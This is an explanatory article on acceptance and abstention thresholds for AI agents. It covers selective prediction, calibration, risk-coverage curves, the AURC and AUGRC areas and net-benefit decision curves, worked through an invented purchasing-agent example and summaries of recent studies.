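# Acceptance and abstention thresholds for AI agents: accepted fraction, constraint violations and net benefit

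## What does it mean to accept only some of an AI agent's outputs?

An acceptance threshold is the minimum score at which an operator uses an AI system's output without further checking. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the chance that the output is right. The operator holds back outputs that score below the threshold. Researchers call this approach selective prediction, selective classification or classification with a reject option, and have studied it since the 1950s. It now has a new use in AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching, calling other software or filling in forms. When an agent makes a mistake, it may already have acted on it, for example by sending a payment.

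An AI agent might buy supplies for a company. An employee asks for forty black office chairs by the 12th, and the agent compares suppliers and drafts a purchase order. The company can let the order go out, discard it, or pass it to a purchasing clerk. Discarding it and passing it on are both forms of abstention, which means withholding an output or action. Passing a case to a person or another system is usually called deferral. The clerk's time and mistakes affect the value of the whole arrangement, but the basic quantities depend only on which orders go out unchecked.

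### Hits, misses and violations

An order is a *hit* if it meets the task's definition of success, including all its hard constraints. Here that means the right chairs, in the right number, on time and within budget. Any other order is a *miss*. A *hard constraint* is a requirement that no accepted output may break, such as the budget limit here or, for an agent that drafts prescriptions, a drug contraindication (a condition that rules out giving a patient the drug). An output that breaks a hard constraint is a *violation*. Every violation is also a miss, but an order for grey chairs within budget is a miss without being a violation.

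With an agent, it is also necessary to decide what counts as one output, which could be a single call to another program or the whole run from request to result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the whole run. It defines an agent's confidence at any step as the probability that the task ends in success, given everything that has happened so far. It uses the final result because a person or a program can check it, whereas a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether one step was "correct".

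Suppose the agent produces N outputs. For output i, let yᵢ = 1 if it is a hit and 0 if it is a miss, and let vᵢ = 1 if it is a violation and 0 if not. The *predicted hit probability* pᵢ is the chance of a hit that a model or scoring procedure assigns to output i. The company uses an output without further checking if pᵢ is at or above the *acceptance threshold* t. Let n(t) be the number of outputs with pᵢ ≥ t. Three quantities describe the result.

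| Quantity | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted fraction | share of all outputs that clear the threshold | C(t) = n(t) / N |
| Accepted hit rate | share of accepted outputs that are hits | H(t) = (sum of yᵢ over accepted outputs) / n(t) |
| Accepted violation rate | share of accepted outputs that are violations | V(t) = (sum of vᵢ over accepted outputs) / n(t) |

Machine-learning researchers call C(t) coverage and 1 − H(t) selective risk. If no output clears the threshold, n(t) is zero and the two rates are undefined.

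H and V are shares of the outputs the company accepts, while C is a share of all outputs. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a single score over all outputs misleads. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those answers right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, so the first looks far better. But the first gives right answers to only 4.95% of all questions and the second to 72%, so by that measure the first looks far worse. Neither measure shows which model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also get 99% right on the 5% of questions where it is most confident. A fair comparison therefore holds the accepted fraction fixed.

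### Calibration and ranking

A predicted hit probability can be good in two separate respects. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the outputs scored 0.8, about 80% are hits. *Ranking* is the ability to put hits above misses. Take 100 outputs, 70 of them hits, and two scoring procedures:

- Scorer A gives every output 0.70: perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts all of them or none.
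- Scorer B gives every hit 0.40 and every miss 0.30: badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.35 accepts all the hits and no misses.

Calibration is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for selection, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also argues. But it does make clear in advance what a threshold means. If scores are calibrated, each output accepted at a threshold of 0.8 has at least an 80% chance of being correct, so the expected error rate among accepted outputs is at most 0.2. With scorer B, a manager who set the threshold at 0.8 would accept nothing, and someone has to find the threshold of 0.35 by checking outputs whose correctness is already known.

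Many scores for agents start out closer to B than to A. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) runs an agent several times on the same task and uses the share of runs that produce the most common answer as the score. If four out of five answers match, the score is 0.8. But an agent can make the same mistake four times, so the score measures agreement, and converting it into a chance of success requires a comparison with known results.

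How much a threshold can gain is limited by how well the scores rank hits above misses. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn hit scores higher than a randomly drawn miss; 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores agents' work with the probabilities that a second language model assigns to it, then accepts the more confident half. On 149 complete runs from tau2, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the AUROC was 0.679, and the hit rate rose from 77.2% over all runs to 86.7% over the accepted half. On 2,388 calls to other software from a benchmark called BFCL, the AUROC was only 0.596, and the hit rate rose from 69.2% to 74.3%. The biggest gain, from 54.2% to 84.3%, came with an AUROC of 0.890, on a test where the researchers had planted a corrupted call. Planted errors may well be easier to spot than an agent's own, so the tau2 figure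 is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### Where the reject option comes from

The idea of accepting only some of a system's outputs began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, applied statistical decision theory to reading characters degraded by poor printing or device noise. The optimum system minimises expected risk, using weights the designer assigns to the consequences of each decision. Alternatively, the designer fixes the share of characters to reject and minimises the error rate at that share. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rejection rule and showed that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated from its reject function, which gives the rejection rate at each setting of the rule.

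Banks had a use for such a rule in processing cheques. The US patent *Courtesy amount read and transaction balancing system* describes two errors a machine can make when reading a cheque's handwritten amount. In a "confusion error", it cannot recognise a character and flags this, so an operator keys in the amount. In a "substitution error", it misreads a character and continues without flagging it. Finding and correcting a substitution error can cost more than the transaction is worth. Rejection lets a bank turn some of these into confusion errors, which are cheaper to fix.

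*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a system that accepted only some of its readings. On a test set of business and personal cheques, it read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%, which exceeded the threshold for economic viability. A bank began using it in June 1996, and it later read millions of cheques a month. On the test set, its accepted fraction was 51%. Its selective risk, the share of accepted cheques it misread, was 1/51, or about 2%. This is twice the 1% error figure because that figure is a share of all cheques.

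Chow's theory covers the case where the designer already knows the probability distributions involved. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, start instead from a finite sample of labelled examples and an unknown distribution, which is the position of anyone who deploys a learned system. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The classifier f maps an input x to a label, and the selection function g gives the probability of accepting that label. Coverage is the expected value of g:

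Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Risk is the average loss over accepted cases, where the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise in the simplest case:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

An acceptance threshold is the special case in which g is 1 when p ≥ t and 0 otherwise. C(t) and 1 − H(t) then estimate, from N observed outputs, two quantities that nobody can observe directly. El-Yaniv and Wiener aim to give a learning system an error limit, say 2%, and get back a classifier that stays within the limit on new cases with high probability while accepting as much as possible.

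They also asked how a classifier could avoid all errors. It could reject every input, but if one of a finite set of candidate classifiers is exactly right, it can instead accept an input only when all the candidates that fit the training examples agree on it. This rule makes no errors, and the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m for m training examples. It does not use a threshold on a confidence score. For infinite families of classifiers, avoiding all errors can require rejecting everything, and some distributions force this even for simple linear classifiers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* later applied the framework to neural networks, with a risk level that the user sets.

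### A threshold outside the model, and a model that declines

The cheque reader applies a rule after recognition to determine what to reject. A language model can also decline on its own, by replying "I don't know" or handing the task to another system. The result looks the same to a user, but the operator has much less control over when the model declines. Zhang and colleagues point out that an operator can get a range of accepted fractions from one model by moving an external threshold, while a model trained to abstain has a single answer rate.

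In tests on factual questions, a model trained with TruthRL, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions as zero, made fewer errors than the original model with a confidence threshold at the same accepted fraction. The TruthRL model gave better answers, but it was only about as good as the threshold at choosing which questions to decline. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using the threshold with the strongest confidence estimate. A model trained for accuracy alone, with a threshold added afterwards, had a mean error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's.

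The threshold can also be written into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the rule on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the number. Without the line, one model's decisions on up to 40% of questions could not have come from using the threshold consistently. For example, it declined at a low threshold and answered at a higher one.

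These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. By Moon's account, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tried abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. A larger model was also sensitive to wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, given a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases to find wordings that worked.

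A model can decline about as often as it should and still decline the wrong problems. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose whether to solve a problem or delegate it before attempting it. One version could solve 81.8% of a set of mathematics problems and chose to solve 82.4%. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every problem.

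An external threshold rules out one of these failures because raising t can never increase the accepted fraction. But it does not ensure that the score is good. When Moon fitted an external threshold's probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than the models' own replies under the "I abstain" line.

### An invented example: 1,000 outputs

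The following numbers are invented. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts 1,000 orders, and its scoring procedure assigns each order one of five values of p. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so among orders with the same p, the share of hits equals p.

| Group | Predicted hit probability p | Outputs | Hits | Misses | Violations (included in misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 3 |
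| 2 | 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 45 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 16 |
| All | | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 47 |

Set the threshold at t = 0.80. Groups 1 and 2 clear it, so the company accepts 600 of the 1,000 orders:

- accepted fraction: 600 / 1,000 = 60%
- accepted hit rate: (285 + 255) / 600 = 540 / 600 = 90%
- accepted violation rate: (3 + 6) / 600 = 9 / 600 = 1.5%

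The accepted hit rate is 90%, not 80%, because the threshold is the lowest score the company will accept, while the hit rate reflects the average score of the accepted orders, here halfway between 0.95 and 0.85. The 400 orders held back consist of 220 good orders and 180 misses, 38 of which are violations. The accepted orders include 60 misses, nine of which break the budget limit. The number of violations cannot be predicted from p alone, because p is the chance of a hit and does not distinguish an order for grey chairs from one that overspends.

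## How do the accepted fraction and the error rate move with the threshold?

At a threshold of 0.80, the purchasing company accepts 60% of its agent's orders, and 10% of those are misses. Every other threshold gives its own pair of numbers, and together the pairs form the *risk-coverage curve*. To draw it, sort the outputs by p from highest to lowest and accept them from the top. After each acceptance, plot the share of outputs accepted so far on the horizontal axis and the share of those that are misses on the vertical axis. The 1,000 invented orders give these points:

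| Threshold | Orders accepted | Accepted fraction | Accepted misses | Miss rate among accepted | Violation rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 30% | 15 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 80% | 120 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 0.50 | 920 | 92% | 180 | 19.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 100% | 240 | 24% | 4.7% |

The miss rate is an average over all accepted orders, so it understates how often the last orders added are misses. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 raises the miss rate from 10% to 15%, but 60 of the 200 extra orders, or 30%, are misses. When the accepted fraction rises from 92% to 100%, three out of four extra orders are misses. Whether the extra orders are worth accepting depends on their own miss rate and on what a miss costs, which net benefit takes into account.

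Violations need a separate curve because the miss rate counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same miss rate at every accepted fraction even though their errors differ in cost. Nine of the 60 misses among the first 600 orders were violations, but the miss column would be the same if all 60 were.

### What the shape depends on

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. As *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the curve unchanged, even if it ruins their calibration. Halving every p would halve the thresholds in the table and leave the other columns unchanged.

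A score that carries no information gives a flat line at the overall miss rate, here 24%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as its baseline. A perfect score would rank all 760 hits above the misses, so the miss rate would stay at zero until the company had accepted 76% of orders, and then climb to 24%. Real scores usually fall in between, but their curves need not rise throughout. Raising the threshold can increase the miss rate if the highest scores go to bad outputs.

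The perfect score also limits the hit rate that any threshold can reach. If a share *a* of all outputs are hits and the operator accepts a fraction *c*, the accepted hit rate cannot exceed *a*/*c* (or 1, if *a*/*c* is larger). At 92% accepted, the company's hit rate cannot exceed 0.76/0.92, or 82.6%, so the miss rate is at least 17.4%. The example's 19.6% is close to that, and a much lower rate at that volume would take a better agent. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, suggest checking this limit before working on confidence scores. They tested eight small language models on patients with ultra-rare diseases, and the best model's first diagnosis was right in only 4.6% of cases. Even if the scores ranked its diagnoses perfectly and a doctor accepted only the top tenth, at most 46% of the accepted diagnoses would be right.

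### Few outputs, tied scores and no outputs at all

The left end of a measured curve is noisy because it is calculated from few outputs. If each order in group 1 has a 5% chance of being a miss and a test covers 20 of them, there is a 36% chance of no misses, a 38% chance of exactly one (a measured rate of 5%), and a 26% chance of two or more (10% or higher). If the first order is a miss, the curve starts at 100%. With 600 accepted orders and a true miss rate of 10%, the standard error is only about 1.2 percentage points. Confidence bounds, covered later, put limits on how far the true rate may be from the measured one.

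Tied scores limit which accepted fractions a threshold can produce. The company's scorer uses only five values, so the only possible fractions are zero and the five in the table. To accept 450 orders, the company would have to take all of group 1 and choose 150 of the 300 tied orders in group 2. A random choice would add 22.5 misses on average, for a miss rate of 8.3%. But the reported rate would be 3.3% if the software listed the hits in group 2 first, and 13.3% if it listed the misses first. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected miss rate under a random order within each tied group.

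Many cases can tie at the threshold. Jiang and colleagues matched 12,741 disease names from medical texts to dictionary entries, and compared two confidence scores on the most confident 10% of matches. With one score, 808 names tied at the threshold, and the reported accuracy of 92.2% came from breaking the tie in the most favourable way. With the other, 49 names tied and the accuracy was 92.9%.

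The miss rate is undefined when nothing is accepted, but some plots start the curve at zero risk, which suggests that a very strict threshold is perfectly safe. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, recommend reporting this endpoint separately instead of giving it an arbitrary risk.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). Let e₍ᵢ₎ be 1 if the output with the i-th highest score is a miss and 0 if it is a hit. The miss rate among the top k outputs is Rₖ, and the area is the average of Rₖ over all k:

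Rₖ = (e₍₁₎ + … + e₍ₖ₎) / k

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better. The example has an AURC of 0.103 if the order within each tied group is random, compared with 0.24 for a useless score and 0.032 for a perfect one.

The area under the curve of error rate against accepted fraction depends on small choices in the calculation, so areas from two papers are comparable only if both calculated them in the same way. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points on the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range of accepted fractions, which runs from 1/n to 1. It also warns that pooling outputs from several versions of a model can give a quite different area from averaging each version's area, because the versions' scores may not be on the same scale.

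AURC also weights errors very unequally. A miss ranked first counts in every Rₖ, and it counts most when k is small. With 1,000 outputs, a miss ranked first adds 0.0075 to the area, while one ranked 500th adds 0.0007, about 11 times less. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a general formula in which AURC is the average error with each error weighted by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with lower scores. The weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

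Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this makes AURC a poor basis for comparing systems. In a constructed case with 20 predictions, one system had lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they also found that one confidence score came with higher accuracy and a better ranking than its rival but had a worse AURC, largely because of a few errors among the most confident predictions. Four of its classifier's 446 errors caused the peaks in the first 27% of the curve. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

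### Counting accepted errors over all outputs

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted misses by all outputs instead of by accepted outputs. They call the result *generalised risk*, and it equals the accepted fraction times the miss rate among accepted outputs. In the example, the two kinds of risk are:

| Accepted fraction | Selective risk (misses / accepted outputs) | Generalised risk (misses / all outputs) |
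|---|---|---|
| 0% | undefined | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 92% | 19.6% | 18% |
| 100% | 24% | 24% |

Selective risk is the probability that an accepted order is wrong. Generalised risk is the probability that a new order will be accepted and wrong, assessed before anyone knows whether it will clear the threshold. Generalised risk is zero when the company accepts nothing, and it never falls as the company accepts more.

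The area under this second curve is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). It runs from 0 to 0.5, and lower is again better. For simple right-or-wrong errors, it depends only on the overall hit rate a and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

In the example, a = 0.76 and the AUROC is 0.794, which gives 0.066. Averaged over all accepted fractions, 6.6% of all orders are misses that the company accepts. A perfect ranking would give 0.029 and a random one 0.12. In this measure, a miss ranked first counts only about twice as much as one ranked in the middle.

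Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set to check that chance did not explain the difference.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* does not use AUGRC as a main measure because AUGRC gives less weight to the low accepted fractions that the paper's evaluation targets. An operator who accepts only the top few per cent of outputs may well want errors there to count heavily. In that paper, AUGRC also ranked systems in nearly the same order as excess AURC, which is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking (the rank correlation was 0.91). Jiang and colleagues note that if two scores rank the same outputs, the accuracy a is the same for both, so AUGRC and AUROC must put them in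 the same order. AUGRC therefore adds nothing to AUROC when choosing between two scorers for one agent. It is more useful for comparing agents that also differ in accuracy.

### When two curves cross

An operator can't tell from either area which system is better at the threshold they use. Suppose the company tries a second scorer on the same 1,000 orders. It is overconfident about some bad orders, so its 300 highest-scoring orders include 30 misses, while the next 300 include only 15. When the company accepts 80% or more of the orders, the two scorers perform the same.

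| | Current scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at 30% accepted | 5% | 10% |
| Miss rate at 60% accepted | 10% | 7.5% |
| Miss rate at 80% accepted | 15% | 15% |
| AURC | 0.103 | 0.117 |
| AUGRC | 0.0663 | 0.0671 |

The curves cross at 45% accepted. Both areas are lower, and so better, for the current scorer, although the AUGRC gap is tiny. But a company that accepts 60% of orders would let through 45 misses with the second scorer and 60 with the current one. Choosing by area would be a mistake for this company because the areas include the second scorer's poor results below 45%, where the company never operates. Traub and colleagues suggest using a partial area when some accepted fractions are irrelevant.

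Jiang and colleagues may have found a case of this when they matched disease names using a standard text-search formula. They compared two confidence scores, the strength of the best match and its lead over the runner-up. The lead had the better AUGRC, 0.102 against 0.113. When 10% of matches were accepted, however, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher using the strength of the best match. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.6 to 17.5 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

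### Comparing systems at the same accepted fraction

The simplest remedy is to compare systems' error rates at the accepted fraction the user needs. *ShiftGuard* reports error rates at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) at 80% and 90%. Comparing at a set fraction suits a company whose clerk has time to check 400 of every 1,000 orders. A company with a fixed limit on errors would instead compare how much each system can accept within that limit, as *When should we trust the annotation?* does.

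Zhang and colleagues matched accepted fractions on a large scale to compare thresholds with models trained to abstain. Each trained model gives a single point instead of a curve of error rate against accepted fraction. If a trained model answered k of the test questions, they took the k most confident answers from the system with a threshold, breaking ties at the cutoff at random, and compared the error rates.

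They used three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Each answered factual questions from memory in three collections (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) with between 3,610 and 11,313 test questions. They trained the models to abstain in three ways:

- R-Tuning teaches a model to follow its answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and an unsure answer counts as an abstention.
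- TruthRL is the reward scheme from the previous section. Besides its usual reward of 0 for abstaining, the researchers tried −0.5 and 0.5.
- UCPO replaces the fixed reward for abstaining with one that it recalculates during training.

Their own method, TAPS, adds a threshold to the accuracy-trained model, as mentioned in the previous section. The table shows TAPS with two confidence scores, semantic entropy and a probe. Semantic entropy samples ten more answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. The figures are error rates among answered questions, averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set. Within each row, all systems answer the same share of questions.

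| Trained to abstain with | Its error rate | Original model, entropy threshold | Original model, probe threshold | TAPS, entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
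| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but it did worse than TruthRL by about three to five points. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at accepted fraction c into parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A threshold doesn't change the answers, so A is zero. In the purchasing example at 60% accepted, r₀ is 0.24 and D is 180/400 = 0.45. The miss rate is therefore 0.40 − 0 − 0.30 = 0.10, which matches the first table.

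For TruthRL with a reward of 0, A averaged 5.1 percentage points. D was about 84%, and a threshold on semantic entropy matched this. With a weaker confidence score, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, D was only 59%. TruthRL's remaining advantage is its better answers, but TAPS can also improve its answers by training for accuracy. That training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 matched comparisons, by 3.6 points on average.

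The averages overstate how consistently the TAPS threshold beats TruthRL. With the probe, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was ahead by an average of 5.1 points on Qwen3-8B but behind by 0.3 on the other two models.

The evidence on control is stronger. Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 changed the share of questions the model answered by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings. In a test of a wider range of rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. The share dropped sharply at −0.9, and raising the reward further made little consistent difference. An operator can add a threshold to a TruthRL model, but this can only reduce the number of answers. On Qwen3-8B, TruthRL with a threshold sometimes beat TAPS at low accepted fractions.

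These results come from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters giving short factual answers, and Zhang and colleagues leave agents and larger models to future work. They also excluded every question on which at least one system produced an unusable output, such as an answer in the wrong format. Most of these failures came from the original models, so the table makes plain thresholds look better than they would in practice, where a company still has to deal with a garbled order drafted by its agent.

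Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 91% of a sample of 300, and in 25 cases it marked a right answer as wrong. The true error rates are therefore probably lower than the table shows. Agreement was similar for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models, so the comparison between them should be more reliable than the rates themselves. The researchers picked the k most confident answers after seeing the scores for the whole test set. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, so the share of answers accepted on new questions may be larger or smaller than planned.

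## When is accepting an output worth the risk?

The purchasing company can read the error rate for each threshold off its curve. Which threshold it should choose depends on how much it gains from a good order and how much it loses on a bad one.

Suppose each good order that goes out unchecked saves €10 of the clerk's time, and each bad one costs €40 in returns and delays. An order held back counts as zero. Write b for the gain from an accepted hit and c for the loss from an accepted miss. If an order has probability p of being a hit, accepting it is worth on average

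p · b − (1 − p) · c

This is zero or more when p is at least

t = c / (b + c)

Here t = 40/50 = 0.8, the *break-even probability*. Accepting an order scored 0.85 gains €2.50 on average, and accepting one scored 0.70 loses €5. The ratio c/b, which equals t/(1 − t), is the *exchange rate*. Here it is 4, so four good orders make up for one bad one. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so a gain of €100 and a loss of €400 would give the same t.

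Both amounts are measured relative to holding the order back. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) assigns a value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome, and shows that t depends on only two differences between these values. If holding back a good order also causes a delay that costs €10, b rises to €20 and t falls to 0.67, so the company should also accept the 200 orders scored 0.70.

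Costs can also differ between orders. If a wrong order for a machine would cost €990 and a right one still saves €10, the order needs at least a 0.99 probability of being right. Violations may cost more than other misses, or the company may rule them out entirely, which the next section covers.

### Chow's price on rejection

Chow's rule for reading printed characters comes from the same argument, but it puts a price on rejection. Let a correct reading cost nothing, an error e and a rejection r. Accepting costs (1 − p) · e on average and rejecting costs r, so the machine should accept when

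p ≥ 1 − r/e

If the clerk's check costs r = €10 and an unchecked bad order costs e = €50, the threshold is again 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Accepting a hit saves the cost of the check, so b = r. Accepting a miss costs e but also saves r, so c = e − r. Putting these into c/(b + c) gives 1 − r/e.

If checks were free, the company would accept only orders that were certain to be right, and if a check cost as much as an error, it would accept every order. The rule assumes that a rejection costs the same whether the order was good or bad. This assumption fails if a clerk overlooks some bad orders. A later section covers the cost and quality of review.

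### Net benefit

The break-even probability applies to one order at a time. To value a whole policy, add up the gains and losses, then divide by b and by the number of outputs N. The result is *net benefit*:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of accepted hits and FP (false positives) the number of accepted misses. Let A be the accepted fraction (C(t) in the first section) and H the accepted hit rate. Then TP/N = A · H and FP/N = A · (1 − H), so

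NB = A · [H − (1 − H) · t/(1 − t)] = A · (H − t)/(1 − t)

*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) uses this form to explain net benefit to doctors. Net benefit is positive only if the hit rate among accepted outputs exceeds t, and its size also depends on the fraction of outputs the operator accepts.

Two thresholds are now in play. The break-even probability t expresses costs. The *cut-off* is the score at which the company starts accepting orders, and it can be set anywhere. With t fixed at 0.8, the 1,000 invented orders give:

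| Cut-off | Accepted hits | Accepted misses | Accepted hit rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.95 | 285 | 15 | 95% | 0.225 |
| 0.85 | 540 | 60 | 90% | 0.300 |
| 0.70 | 680 | 120 | 85% | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 740 | 180 | 80.4% | 0.020 |
| 0.25 (accept everything) | 760 | 240 | 76% | −0.200 |

A net benefit of 0.300 is equivalent to accepting 300 good orders and no bad ones out of 1,000. At €10 per good order, that is worth €3,000. Accepting all 1,000 orders would lose €2,000, even though 76% of them are good.

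Accepting orders is better than accepting none if more than 80% of the accepted orders are hits, but a cut-off that achieves this may not be the best one. At a cut-off of 0.70, 85% of accepted orders are hits, yet the company earns €1,000 less than at a cut-off of 0.85, because only 70% of the 200 extra orders are hits.

We can also use net benefit to compare the two models from the first section, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. At t = 0.8, the first model's net benefit is 0.048 and the second's is 0.400. At t = 0.95, they are 0.040 and −0.800. The second model gives 67.05 more right answers per 100 questions and 7.95 more wrong ones, so it is better when the harm from a wrong answer is less than 8.4 times the benefit of a right one, or when t is below about 0.89.

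When the company accepts 60% of orders, the second purchasing scorer from the previous section has a net benefit of 0.375, compared with 0.300 for the current one. When two scorers accept the same fraction, the one with the higher accepted hit rate has the higher net benefit for any t. So a company whose clerk can check exactly 400 orders can compare scorers without knowing its costs.

### Reading a decision curve

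Few operators know t exactly, so it helps to plot net benefit over a range of values. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced such a plot, the *decision curve*, in 2006 to evaluate medical prediction models. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published a formula similar to net benefit in 1884 for judging tornado forecasts, with a profit for each correct warning and a loss for each false one. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that decision curves need only the relative values of the outcomes, not their absolute values.

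In medicine, accepting an output corresponds to treating a patient, and a hit to a patient who has the disease. Thresholds are often low because missing a disease is usually worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. At t = 0.1, a doctor tolerates nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The same formula applies to an agent that acts without supervision, but it usually needs a t well above 0.5.

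The horizontal axis shows t, the vertical axis shows net benefit, and the cut-off moves with t. Two simple policies serve as comparisons. Accepting nothing always gives zero. Accepting everything gives a − (1 − a) · t/(1 − t), where a is the overall hit rate. The example's curve runs through these points:

| Break-even probability t | Exchange rate | Scorer with cut-off at t | Accept everything | Accept nothing |
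|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.520 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.150 | −1.400 | 0 |

At any given value of t, the policy with the higher curve has the greater net benefit. A difference of 0.01 is equivalent to one more accepted hit per 100 outputs. At t = 0.2, a miss does so little harm that using the scorer is no better than accepting everything. The scorer adds the most, 0.350, at t = 0.76, where accepting everything and accepting nothing are equally good. Above t = 0.95, the scorer accepts nothing, so its net benefit is zero.

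Hoessly notes that net benefit curves often shrink towards zero at high thresholds, which makes differences between them hard to see. He suggests also plotting H, the hit rate among accepted outputs, against the threshold t. The model beats accepting nothing wherever H is above the diagonal H = t. This plot should suit agents, whose thresholds are usually high.

### When the scores are miscalibrated

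Setting the cut-off equal to t is right if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the purchasing scorer is overconfident and gives the first three groups scores of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.84, while their true hit rates remain 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70. Groups 4 and 5 still score below 0.8, but a cut-off of 0.8 now accepts group 3, and net benefit falls from 0.300 to 0.200.

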